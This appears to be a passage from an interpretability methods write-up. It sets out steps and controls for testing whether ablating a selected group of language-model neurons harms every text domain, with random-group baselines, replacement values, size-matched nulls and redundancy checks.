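1. Select the neurons using some of the documents from each domain, and keep the other documents, and ideally one whole domain, for testing.
2. Ablate the group and record the rise in loss in each domain separately.
3. Do the same with at least 19 random groups, each with the same number of neurons from every layer and with similar typical activations.
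4. Repeat the test with different replacement values, such as zero, the neuron's mean in that domain and its value on another sentence.
5. Repeat the selection on other samples of text, and check whether the neurons that appear on most of the lists give the same result.

If the selected group does more damage than all 19 random groups, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. A group that the model uses in every domain should pass this test in each one. Comparing damage between domains is harder, because the same ablation can change activations more in one domain than in another. Replacing activations with each domain's own mean reduces this problem. An effect that appears only when activations are set to zero may be an artefact, as Han and colleagues warned.

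It also helps to vary how many neurons are zeroed. Armstrong and colleagues zeroed between 0.5% and 20% of neurons, and for languages the damage levelled off at about 5%. If only a small group is tested, zeroing it may look harmless because backup neurons compensate for the loss.

Random groups can still be a weak control if ablating the selected neurons changes the residual stream more than ablating the random groups does. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a stricter control for blocks of an image model. It disturbs the block's output by the same amount as ablation, but in a way unrelated to what the block computed. For neurons, the equivalent would be to add a random vector of the same length as the change caused by ablation. If this did as much damage as the ablation, the damage would be little evidence of the neurons' function.

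Two further measurements would help detect redundancy. The first compares the damage from ablating the whole group with the sum of the damage from ablating each neuron separately. If ablating the group does more damage, that suggests its neurons back each other up. The second scores the remaining neurons again after the group is ablated. Neurons whose scores rise sharply may be backups or counterweights, and ablating them together with the group would show how much of the group's effect they had masked.

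None of these checks can show that the method found the right neurons, because nobody knows in advance which neurons are domain-invariant. Comparing the list with one from another attribution method would only show whether the two methods agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem in unlearning research by choosing which weights will store a piece of knowledge before the model learns it. Researchers could similarly train a small model that has to use a known group of neurons for every domain, then check whether those neurons have high or low mutual information with the domain label.
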